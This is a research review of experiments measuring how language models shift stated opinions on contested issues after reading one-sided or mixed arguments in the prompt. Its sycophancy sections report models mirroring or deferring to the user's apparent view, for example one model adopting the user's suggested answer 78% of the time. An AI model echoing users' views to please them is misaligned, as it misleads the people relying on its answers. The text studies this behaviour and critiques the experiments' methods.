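# How language models incorporate arguments from a prompt into their stated opinions

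## What counts as taking up an argument

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually answer when asked for their opinion on a contested topic such as school uniforms or drone strikes. If the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) also contains arguments for either side, the answer often moves toward that side.

Two research groups have found this pattern. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3, human-written arguments on debates in US public life. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, found it in models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku while rerunning political psychology experiments originally done on people. But on some issues in *MILLSTONE* the arguments had no effect on the models' answers, and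 on a few the answers moved away from the position argued for. Most of the models in both studies have newer successors, which may behave differently.

### Asking a model for its opinion

A stated opinion is the answer a model gives to a question of opinion, whether or not any inner conviction lies behind it. Whether a language model can hold beliefs depends on how demanding the definition of belief is. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) starts from Daniel Dennett's view that even a thermostat has beliefs, then tests models for the consistency one would expect of a believer. Models of about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, scored under 70% for giving the same answer to paraphrases of a question. Experiments on arguments don't need to settle whether models have beliefs. They can treat the probabilities a model reports as behavioural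 commitments, as *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) does, and anyone can check those commitments against each other.

Researchers collect stated opinions in three main formats. In a forced choice, the model picks one of two positions; one MILLSTONE template adds "No neutral responses allowed." On a rating scale, the model gives a number. Most of the experiments that Pate and colleagues reran used a scale of 1 to 7 for opposition or support. In an open answer, the model writes freely and the text then has to be classified. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked for texts such as a blog post on a proposition and had GPT-4 label each one as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. GPT-4's labels were 99% to 100% accurate on 200 texts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand.

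Forced-choice answers are the easiest to count, and the format rules out "it depends". Some researchers skip the written answer and use the probability the model assigns to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each possible reply. This method is risky. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier work in which the most likely first token often did not match what the model wrote when it could answer at length.

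One answer is rarely enough to show whether an argument changed a model's stated opinion. At ordinary settings, a model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce "yes" now and "no" a minute later. A single "yes" could come from a model that answers yes 51% of the time or 99% of the time. Triedman and Shmatikov therefore asked each question 15 times in each of six wordings, for 90 answers, and Pate and colleagues generated at least 44 answers per condition. For a yes/no question on which a model splits evenly, 44 independent answers give a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, and 90 give about 5. Researchers can also remove the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero. The answer then hardly varies between runs, but a near-tie looks the same as a settled view.

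### How fragile the answers are

Repetition deals with chance. It does nothing about the wording of the question, and there the record is poor.

In early 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. The models included versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. When they were not instructed to choose an option, most models usually gave no valid answer. Three of the four GPT versions never gave one, and even the most compliant model, a Mistral model, did so only 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 contained arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals.

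Pressing models harder to answer ("or I will lose my job") worked on some, had little effect on GPT-4, and made the Llama 2 models less willing to answer. Among the models that did answer, small changes in the wording of a question changed their responses. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten paraphrases, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. On about a third of the propositions, each model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text, and no proposition showed the opposite shift.

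The problem persists in newer models. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared factual questions with opinion and value questions in four model families, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen (they do not give the versions). They changed each prompt in ways that should preserve its meaning, then measured the share of variants that produced the model's most common answer, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed.

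| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion and value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout and formatting | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels (1, 2, 3 for A, B, C) | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent wording | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Opinion questions are less stable in every row. The top row calls for some caution, though, because the paper explains how the researchers mapped substituted labels back to their original options but describes no such step for shuffled options on the survey questions. If they compared letters rather than contents, a model that kept the same opinion when the options were reordered would count as inconsistent. This possibility is hard to dismiss because the score is below 0.5 even on factual questions, where the right answer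 should keep the model consistent.

Other recent work finds that the order of options has little effect on average. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in models, reversing the response options changed the mean score by 0.03, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Both results can be right, because an average over many questions stays the same if as many answers flip one way as the other, whereas a consistency score counts every flip.

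Ratings shift more when two things change at once. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a check that reworded the question and reversed the five-point scale. After the reversed scores were converted back, ratings of the same tweets differed by 1.05 points on average, and ratings of the same news items by 0.81. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that superficial format changes often moved models' survey answers further than real differences between cultures move people's.

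A model's answer can even depend on whether a question is phrased as "A or B?" or "yes or no?". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, binary questions about legal texts in both formats. In English, the models leaned toward the word "no", although Braun had expected them to agree with whatever a survey asserts, as people tend to do. GPT-4o chose the second option in 37% of the "A or B?" questions and said "no" to 63% of the same questions in yes/no form. Four of the five models still leaned toward "no" when asked "Do you disagree…?", where "no" means agreement. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

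MILLSTONE's own figures may contain a trace of the same problem. On six of the twelve issues that most divide its models, Llama 3.1 8B favours the "pro" side in exactly 83.3% of answers, or five sixths. This would happen if the model answered one way under five of the six wordings and the other way under the sixth, so the apparent five-to-one preference could be an effect of one awkward template.

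### Measuring the shift

All this makes it unwise to infer a model's opinion from one questionnaire. Argument uptake is a more modest measure, the shift in a stated opinion toward the side of an argument in the prompt, relative to a baseline in which the same question comes with no arguments. If a template tilts a model toward "no" by the same amount with and without arguments, the tilt largely cancels out. Some sensitivity to the prompt's format remains, because adding arguments also lengthens the prompt and changes its layout. A careful experiment would therefore include a condition with irrelevant text of the same length.

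For a yes/no question, three shares are enough:

- p0, the share of answers that say "yes" with no arguments (the baseline);
- p+, the share with one-sided arguments for "yes";
- p−, the share with one-sided arguments for "no".

Uptake toward "yes" is p+ − p0, and uptake toward "no" is p0 − p−. One-sided here means that every argument in the prompt favours the same answer.

In an invented example, a model answers "yes" 30% of the time at baseline (p0 = 0.30), 70% after arguments for "yes" (p+ = 0.70) and 10% after arguments for "no" (p− = 0.10). The arguments for "yes" move the rate by 40 percentage points and the arguments for "no" by 20. Because the rate starts at 30%, it can rise by up to 70 points but fall by at most 30, so the difference doesn't by itself show that the model is twice as receptive to arguments for "yes".

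Log-odds allow for this. The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are −0.85 at a probability of 0.30, +0.85 at 0.70, and −2.20 at 0.10, so the shift toward "yes" is 1.69 and the shift toward "no" is 1.35. The ratio between the shifts is two to one in probability but only about five to four in log-odds, so much of the apparent asymmetry came from the floor at zero. Log-odds are also the natural unit for Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, because evidence of a given strength adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting probability.

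The floor and the ceiling at 100% matter a good deal in practice. In MILLSTONE, 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue had a baseline of at least 95% for one side, so further arguments for that side could add at most 5 points. On the log-odds scale, a move from 0.95 to 0.99 is a change of 1.65, nearly as much as the 40-point jump in the example, but in a sample of 90 answers it reflects a change in only about four. At exactly 0 or 100% the log-odds are infinite, and an analyst has to add a small correction or drop the measure. It is worth reporting both measures, because percentage points overstate asymmetry near the edges and log-odds magnify noise there.

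### One shift, several causes

Even if the shift is real and reasonably large, it could happen in at least four ways, and we cannot distinguish them from the three shares alone.

A model's answer may depend on what the arguments claim and how well they support it. An experimenter can test this by replacing strong arguments with weak ones while keeping the side, topic and length the same. If the answer shifts by the same amount, the content of the arguments isn't causing the shift. One of the human experiments that Pate and colleagues reran includes this kind of variation.

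A model might instead be showing sycophancy, which is agreement with what the user appears to believe or want *because* the user appears to believe or want it. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, is favouring the user's beliefs over truthful answers, but this is hard to apply to a question with no agreed true answer. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues count five ways that researchers measure sycophancy. Testing whether the user's apparent view causes the agreement requires an experiment that keeps the claim the same and changes who makes it. Atwell and colleagues do this with three versions of a prompt: one with no opinion in it, one in which an unnamed third party predicts an outcome, and one in which the user does. They measure sycophancy as the additional shift when the prediction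 comes from the user rather than the third party, and they find such a shift across several models and three kinds of judgment, including moral judgment.

They also point out a weakness in the control, which is that mentioning an outsider's support for only one side may already hint at the user's view. One-sided arguments in an otherwise neutral prompt may give the same hint, because somebody chose to include them.

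*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested whether models adopt a claim to please the reader by varying who would see their answers. The study used Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, and the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6 from OpenAI. The researchers took exam questions that the models could answer correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible source. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. So on factual questions, a wish to please the reader seems to explain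 little of the shift in these four models. The study did not include opinion questions, where results could differ because there is no answer key to contradict the user.

A simpler explanation is that the model is copying. It may favour an option because the prompt repeats that option's words, whether the prompt supports or attacks that option. MILLSTONE swaps the order of the options, which guards against position bias but not against copying. A sharper test would use arguments that repeat one side's wording in order to attack it. If an essay keeps quoting "school uniforms should be mandatory" and rebuts it each time, a model that copies should move toward "yes", while a model that weighs the arguments should move toward "no".

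Finally, the model may have had no stated opinion to change because it opted out, meaning that it refused or failed to give one. Adding arguments to the prompt can stop a model from opting out. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of MILLSTONE's baseline answers, but it stopped doing so once the prompt contained any arguments, even evenly balanced ones. The published percentages work out to 13 answers for gun control, 2 against and 75 opt-outs. Baseline support is therefore 14% of all 90 answers but 87% of the 15 that took a side. If the lower figure is the baseline, arguments *against* gun control could appear to raise support for it simply by getting the model to answer. Reporting "yes", "no" and opt-outs separately, and adding a condition with balanced arguments as a second baseline, would avoid this problem.

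### Two meanings of "base"

Pate and colleagues write that "base LLMs" incorporate the arguments they receive. By this they mean models without a persona prompt, which is an instruction to answer as a person with given traits, such as age or political party. The models are finished products, such as GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, that have been trained to follow instructions.

Most machine-learning papers use "base model" differently, to mean a model trained only to predict text, before any tuning to follow instructions or converse. Röttger and colleagues use the term this way. "Pretrained-only" is the clearer name. Such a model may not answer a survey question at all, because the next survey question is also a plausible continuation of the text.

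Reading Pate and colleagues' phrase in the machine-learning sense would turn a result about tuned assistants into a claim that learning to predict text is enough to make a model take up arguments. It would also seem to imply that the later tuning, in which companies reward models for answers that people like, plays no part. Their experiments test neither idea, because every model answered without a persona by default and they didn't include the untuned counterpart of any chat model.

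## Experiments that give a model arguments for one side

The simplest way to test how arguments affect a model's answers is to put arguments for one side before a question and compare the answers with the baseline. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, gave four models an argument supporting or refuting each of 62 political claims. In MILLSTONE, Triedman and Shmatikov mixed arguments for and against in varying proportions on 107 public debates. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, put three to seven one-sentence arguments, all supporting the same answer, before each of 30 questions.

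In all three studies, answers moved toward the arguments on average, with many exceptions. Kaur and MILLSTONE include arguments for both sides of each issue, so they can check whether opposite arguments move a model in opposite directions. Cisneros-Velarde includes only arguments for answering "yes" or "I agree", so a model that became more agreeable after any long prompt would produce the same result. None of the three studies includes a model released after 2025.

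### Political claims argued both ways

Kaur took the claims from the Political Compass Test. Röttger and colleagues had found that models' answers to this test were very sensitive to wording. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each claim, and Kaur checked their quality by hand. Kaur tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2, Mistral and Cohere's Command-R, converted the models' answers to a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), and averaged them over ten runs with paraphrased prompts.

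In the single-turn version, the argument and the claim are in the same message. The table below shows the averages over all 62 claims. Its last column is the supporting average minus the refuting average.

| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Refuting argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 | 1.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
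| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 | 1.37 |

Every model agreed more after supporting arguments than after refuting ones, but two of the eight shifts from the baseline did not match the direction of the arguments. Supporting arguments did not raise DeepSeek's average, and refuting arguments moved Llama 3.2 toward agreement by 0.38.

In the multi-turn version, the model answers first and receives the argument in a second message. In this version, refuting arguments lowered Llama's average from −0.29 to −0.62, as expected. DeepSeek's averages and variances match to two decimal places across both versions, even though Kaur reports different shift sizes for the two, so one set may be a copying error.

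Those shift sizes, the paper's main measure of magnitude, average how far each answer moved in either direction. They range from 0.48 to 1.07 in single-turn prompts and from 0.53 to 1.44 in multi-turn ones. Because direction is ignored, random changes and changes away from the argument count as much as changes toward it. Some of the sizes also don't fit the averages in the table. Mistral's average rose by 1.07 after supporting arguments, but its mean shift size is 0.82, which is impossible if both figures cover the same answers. Three other figures have the same problem. For these reasons, I trust the direction of Kaur's results more than their size.

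Kaur also counts how often a rating rose. In all four models, ratings rose more than half the time with supporting arguments and less than half the time with refuting arguments. The result for refuting arguments is weaker, because a rating that didn't rise may have stayed the same rather than fallen.

The effect varied widely between claims, which the averages don't show. Ratings barely changed on "No one can feel naturally homosexual" or on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public. They changed readily on whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation, and on whether charity is better than social security. Kaur attributes the rigidity on subjects such as pornography to safety training. That explanation is plausible for pornography but less so for penalising businesses, and the experiment doesn't test it.

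Kaur also ran a multi-turn test that presented whichever argument opposed the model's first answer, and the models often reversed their answers. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses its arguments the same way. This design needs a control that repeats the question without any argument, because a model whose answers vary will sometimes switch sides by chance.

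Finally, Kaur looked at argument strength, using an IBM collection of 30,497 crowd-written arguments on 71 propositions, each argument labeled for quality. The abstract reports that the effect "correlates with argument strength". Kaur supports this with a chart but gives no correlation coefficient, and the accompanying discussion covers only the direction of the shifts. It is therefore unclear whether strong arguments moved these models further than weak ones, or by how much. Knowing this would help show what causes the shift.

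### What added text does by itself

Llama agreed more with claims after the prompt included arguments against them. The arguments may not have caused this shift, since adding any kind of text to a prompt can change a model's answers.

D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, measured this on the same 62 claims. They inserted the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each claim. Six articles described everyday objects such as a table or a sink, six musical genres, and six US presidents. The model wrote a free answer, a second model classified the answer's stance, and the questionnaire's scoring converted the stances into an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). Ten question wordings, combined with four ways of pressing the model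 to take a side, gave 40 pairs of scores for each paragraph.

The main results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B edited to stop it refusing, because the ordinary version took no clear stance in about 35% of answers. The paragraph about tables moved the edited model's economic score 1.19 points to the right, and the paragraphs about bottles, cups and plates moved it 1.07, 1.02 and 0.91 points. For comparison, the test's publishers placed Donald Trump and Joe Biden about one point apart on this axis in 2020. The sink and chair paragraphs produced smaller economic shifts that were not statistically significant, but the sink paragraph moved the social score 0.97 points toward the authoritarian end. The model began some answers as if it were the object described, as in "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends), I don't have personal beliefs".

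The object paragraphs had little effect on two versions of Mistral 7B. The edited Llama also differs from the ordinary one in more than its refusals. When the ordinary model took a stance, the edited one received the same label only 68% of the time.

Still, this is a good reason to argue both sides. If extra text raises every rating by the same amount, it doesn't change the difference between ratings after supporting arguments and ratings after refuting ones. Kaur's single-turn figures for Llama 3.2 (up 0.88 after support, up 0.38 after refutation) could combine a general rise of 0.63 with a shift of 0.25 toward the side argued. DeepSeek's could combine a general fall of 0.48 with a shift of 0.44 toward the side argued. These splits are only arithmetic, since Kaur had no condition with neutral text to check them against.

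### Mixing arguments for and against

Triedman and Shmatikov took 517 "pro" and 498 "con" arguments from ProCon, a website where Encyclopaedia Britannica summarises public debates. Many of the site's questions lean one way ("Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?"), so the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite them neutrally.

Each question then appeared with one of four mixes of arguments:

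- none, as the baseline;
- one-sided, with arguments for "pro" only or for "con" only;
- three to one in favour of either side, which the paper calls "clear and convincing";
- balanced, with equal numbers for each side.

The order of the arguments was random. Each of the five models tested on all 107 issues received 105,930 prompts, including several versions of the uneven and balanced mixes. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini on only ten issues, chosen because the first five models disagreed strongly on them.

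The pattern is clearest in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on removing historic statues. Its answers split 50–50 when the prompt contained no arguments. All of them supported removal when the prompt gave only arguments for it, and 97.2% opposed removal when the prompt gave only arguments against it. With three arguments for removal and one against, 93.3% of answers supported removal, but with three against and one for, only 59.4% opposed it.

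#### The open-mindedness score

To compare models, Triedman and Shmatikov condense all these shifts into one number per issue, from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (sum of weight × change × flip) / 9

Here "change" is the absolute difference between the share of "pro" answers under a given mix and the share at baseline. "Flip" is 1 if the most common answer differs from the most common baseline answer, and 0 otherwise. The weight is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one mix and 3 for a balanced one, so a reversal counts for more when the arguments are more balanced. In the paper's example, a model answers "pro" 67% of the time at baseline and 14% of the time after a three-to-one mix against the "pro" side. Its majority answer flips, so this mix adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum, or about 12 points to the score. A model's overall score is its average across issues.

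(The formal definition in the paper uses the share of whichever answer is most common. Read literally, a complete reversal from 100% "pro" to 100% "con" would then count as no change. The worked example uses the "pro" share throughout, which must be what the researchers intended.)

The score is hard to interpret because a model would reach 100 only if it switched from all "pro" to all "con" under every mix of arguments, including the one in which every argument is "pro". A model that starts at 100% "pro", always sides with the majority of the arguments and keeps its position when they are balanced would score 33.

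The score measures only reversals, weighted by how easily they happen. Shifts that stop short of a reversal, or that strengthen an existing lean, add nothing to it. A score of 7 therefore doesn't mean that arguments changed 7% of answers. Excluding the balanced prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 7.3 points for its answers on statues if its tied baseline counts as "pro", and 15.2 if it counts as "con".

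| Model | All 107 issues | Ten divisive issues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.14 | 7.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.25 | 7.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.40 | 6.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.38 | 7.06 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.19 | 6.57 |
| Grok 3 | – | 10.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 9.40 |
| GPT-4o | – | 7.76 |
| Grok 3 mini | – | 5.67 |

Grok 3 scores 39% above the median. Model size explains little of the difference in scores. Grok 3 scores nearly twice as high as its mini version, but GPT-4o scores below GPT-4o mini, and the two Llama models score similarly, although one is fifty times the size of the other.

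Claude Opus 4 may have ranked first on the full benchmark partly because of its refusals. It declined to take a side in more than 30% of baseline answers on 19 issues, including sanctuary cities (68.9%), reparations for slavery (74.4%) and socialism in America (76.7%). The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average.

When arguments in the prompt end these refusals, the formula can count the change as open-mindedness. On gun control, refusal was Opus 4's most common baseline answer, and only 14% of its answers were "pro". If balanced arguments then led it to split evenly between the two sides, its majority answer would have "flipped", and it would earn about 12 points on the issue even though the arguments hadn't persuaded it of either side. Opus 4's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash shrinks from 0.89 points to 0.14 on the ten-issue set, which leaves out topics where refusal was Opus 4's most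 common answer. This suggests that refusals contributed to the lead but doesn't prove it, because the ten issues differ from the rest in other ways too.

#### Where the arguments failed

In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model started at 95% or more on one side, so only arguments for the other side could shift its answers much. On 21 issues, all five fully tested models started this far to the same side. For example, they agreed that golf is a sport and that schools should not ban books. Each of the five also had issues on which even one-sided arguments did not shift its answers.

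Answers sometimes moved away from the side the arguments supported. In the paper's most dramatic case, one-sided arguments against a TikTok ban increased Llama 3.1 8B's support for the ban by 12.2 percentage points, or 11 answers out of 90. If a model's answers split evenly, the difference between two samples of that size has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a few gaps this large could arise by chance among the benchmark's roughly one thousand comparisons.

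Most of the other wrong-way shifts are tiny. Claude 3.5 Haiku had 13, averaging 1.1 points, or one answer in 90. Gemini 2.0 Flash had four and Llama 3.1 8B three. Claude Opus 4 had 26, averaging 3.0 points, which Triedman and Shmatikov attribute to its baseline refusals.

### One side per question

Cisneros-Velarde's questions are about history, politics and religion. One asks whether the Great Schism, the medieval split between the Catholic and Orthodox churches, was a good religious event. The arguments are plain statements without rhetorical devices. For example, one says that the schism allowed distinct Christian traditions to develop. GPT-5 drafted the arguments, and Cisneros-Velarde checked each one for relevance and accuracy. He gave the 132 arguments to gpt-oss-120b (an OpenAI model that anyone can download), Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

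The prompts varied in three ways. The answer options were either "YES" and "NO" or "I agree" and "I disagree". The question was either direct or phrased as a statement to confirm ("The Great Schism was a good religious event. Right?"). The arguments appeared in the prompt either as a block of text or as an invented dialog in which the model has already said yes to each one in turn.

Each model answered each question 50 times per condition, and the question was classified by the majority of answers as positive (agreeing with the arguments), negative or neutral. Neutral covers refusals and answers that gave both sides. Cisneros-Velarde set the temperature to zero, so the 50 answers are close to one answer repeated. The effective sample is therefore the 30 questions, each of which accounts for 3.3 percentage points of a result.

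Here are three results for direct questions from the paper's first table, converted from percentages to numbers of questions. Each cell gives the baseline count, then the count with arguments.

| Model and format | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, yes/no, block | 3 → 13 | 27 → 17 | 0 → 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, yes/no, block | 4 → 18 | 9 → 5 | 17 → 7 |
| Mistral 7B, agree/disagree, dialog | 1 → 5 | 20 → 1 | 9 → 24 |

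Without arguments, Llama 3.3 70B answers "no" to 27 questions and "yes" to three. With arguments, it answers "no" to 17 and "yes" to 13. The appendix shows that 11 answers moved toward the arguments and one moved away, while 16 stayed at "no". Even in this fairly clear case, more than half of the answers stayed the same.

The gain is larger for gpt-oss-120b, at 14 questions, but it has a different source. The breakdown implies that the model was neutral on nine of these questions at baseline and answered "no" to only five. As with Claude Opus 4, much of the effect comes from the model taking a side where it had been neutral.

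The number of questions on which Mistral 7B disagrees falls from 20 to one. Of the 19 answers that changed, 15 became neutral, so the shift does not amount to persuasion. Its answer to the one question on which it had originally agreed also moved away from the position the arguments supported.

The arguments persuaded the model on more than half of the questions in only three of the 40 combinations of model and prompt format. Given a block of arguments and then asked directly whether it agreed, Gemma 3 4B still disagreed on 27 of 30 questions. When the prompts asked the model to confirm a statement with a yes or no, every model was neutral on every question at baseline, and the arguments changed only one answer, from neutral to "no" (Mistral 7B again). These results are so uniform that I suspect a problem with the format or with how the software read the answers. Llama 3.3 70B did answer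 "no" to the same questions when asked directly.

More arguments didn't reliably work better than fewer. Political questions changed most often and religious ones least.

#### Swapping the arguments

With only one side argued, the study needs another way to rule out a general drift toward "yes". Cisneros-Velarde therefore replaced each question's arguments with those belonging to another question, either from the same class (history, politics or religion) or from a different one. For direct yes/no questions with block text, the share of positive answers changed from the baseline by these amounts, in percentage points:

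| Model | Own arguments | Swapped, same class | Swapped, other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +46.7 | +6.7 | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +33.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +23.3 | −13.3 | −16.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +20.0 | 0.0 | −16.7 |

The gains nearly all vanish, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain them. However, the block prompt printed in the paper for this format includes the conclusion ("Then, the Great Schism was a good religious event.") just before the question. If all prompts of this type did, a model could repeat that sentence without using the arguments, and the swap might have removed both the conclusion and the arguments.

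The paper's tables contain exceptions to its claim that any change of arguments reduced positive answers. On direct agree/disagree questions, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B kept their entire gain when the arguments came from another question in the same class. Gemma's gain was 40 points in the dialog format, and Mistral's was 53 in the block format. Every entry for these two models matches the original experiment exactly, so either the swap made no difference or someone entered the same figures twice.

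Most of these gains disappeared when the arguments came from a different class, but Gemma still gained 16.7 points in the dialog format. The invented exchange may have caused part of that gain, since a model may continue the pattern when the prompt shows it saying "I agree" several times in a row.

### Sycophancy or content?

Kaur interprets the shifts as sycophancy, with models adapting to what the user believes. But the prompts introduce each text only as "An argument in favour of" the claim, or against it, with no indication that the user holds that view. A model that changes its answer because an argument is good would produce the same shifts. An earlier version of the paper, subtitled *Argument Driven Opinion Shifts*, reported "some degree" of sycophancy. The published version, subtitled *Argument Driven Sycophancy*, has nearly the same figures but makes the stronger claim that models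 mirror the stance expressed by the user.

Cisneros-Velarde argues that the models are not merely pleasing the user. If they were, the content of the arguments shouldn't matter, but swapping in unrelated arguments works much less well.

I don't think this follows. Someone who lists three merits of the Great Schism and then asks whether it was a good thing has more or less revealed their own view, while someone who first describes the violence of the French Revolution has not. A sycophantic model would therefore change its stated opinion only in the first case, and so would a model that weighs arguments. The swap shows that the text has to be relevant to have an effect, at least for the larger models, but not whether they treat relevant text as evidence about the question or about the person asking.

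A relevant text can also shift a model's answers without arguing for or against the claims in the questionnaire. In D'Avenia and Basile's experiment, the opening of Donald Trump's Wikipedia article moved the edited Llama 3.1 8B to the right by 5.25 points on the economic axis, more than four times as far as the paragraph about tables did. The opening of Barack Obama's article moved it to the left by 1.58 points. In some answers, the model started talking like the president in question. This looks like association or imitation, which neither "sycophancy" nor "content" describes well.

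MILLSTONE provides some evidence against the idea that models just infer the asker's side. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, in every answer when given only arguments against it. With three arguments against and one in favour, opposition fell to 6.7%. That mix should still suggest that the asker dislikes the law, so a model that sided with the asker should have kept opposing it. But a single dissenting argument may make the prompt look like a neutral briefing, so that the model returns to its own baseline. The example is also extreme, although eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single contrary argument moved answers by more than 50 points.

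Another MILLSTONE result gives the content reading weaker support than it appears to. For each argument, Triedman and Shmatikov calculated the "pro" share across all the prompts containing it, then compared models. The median correlation was 0.72 within a model family and 0.51 between families. They take this to mean that the same arguments tend to persuade different models. But "pro" arguments will have high "pro" shares in any model that takes up arguments at all, so two models could correlate well even if neither distinguished good arguments from bad ones.

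Newer assistants show a similar pattern in conversation. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user talked to 13 assistants about 38 contested topics in Brazilian Portuguese. The median assistant mirrored the user's side on 50% of topics when the user kept asking for its opinion, and on 79% when the user debated instead. Nogueira and colleagues present this as confirming and extending Kaur's finding. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the user's stated view, because the simulated user announces a side in the first message and then argues for it.

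The clearest evidence on this question comes from tests about facts rather than opinions. Shapira and colleagues compared users with credible sources in tests of four GPT-5.6 and Claude models. They also told the models what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly. The higher the percentage, the more often the models followed the source, as one would expect if they treat a claim in the prompt as evidence.

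Shapira and colleagues' comparison of models suggests that deferring to the user and responding to evidence may be largely the same tendency, with the user as one source among several. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 78% of the time, and Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%, even though half of the suggestions in this test were correct. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates, although they mentioned only the user. The team also found that removing weights involved in sycophancy from smaller open models weakened other kinds of updating.

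All of this concerns bare assertions about questions with a right answer. Atwell and colleagues' comparison of users with third parties also covers moral judgment, but it too uses stated views rather than developed arguments. For opinions, an experimenter could distinguish sycophancy from a response to the arguments by keeping the arguments the same and varying the user's view. The same arguments for school uniforms could come from a user who supports uniforms, one who opposes them and wants to understand the other side, and one who gives no view. A sycophantic model's answer should follow the user's view, while the answer of a model responding to the arguments should move toward uniforms in all three cases, and move further when the arguments are better.

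## How people respond to arguments, for and against

A model that changes its answer after reading three arguments seems easily swayed only if people would have kept theirs. A famous 1979 experiment suggested that they would, and that reading evidence on both sides of a dispute makes people more convinced of what they already thought. Larger experiments since then have mostly found that people on both sides move a little toward whatever they read, with the main exception being arguments that insult them.

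### The case for resistance

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and both reported that their views had shifted further toward the side they started on. Mixed evidence can push opposing groups further apart because people accept welcome findings at face value and look for flaws in unwelcome ones. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation.

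*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that people's goals influence which memories and rules of inference they bring to a question. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. In most of the later debate, "motivated reasoning" means the directional kind. For example, a student who wants to believe in their academic future may recall past successes more readily than failures, and then feel that they reached their conclusion by looking at the evidence.

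But Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they often give way to strong arguments. Her theory therefore predicts that people will judge evidence unevenly, but not that arguments against a view will usually backfire by strengthening it.

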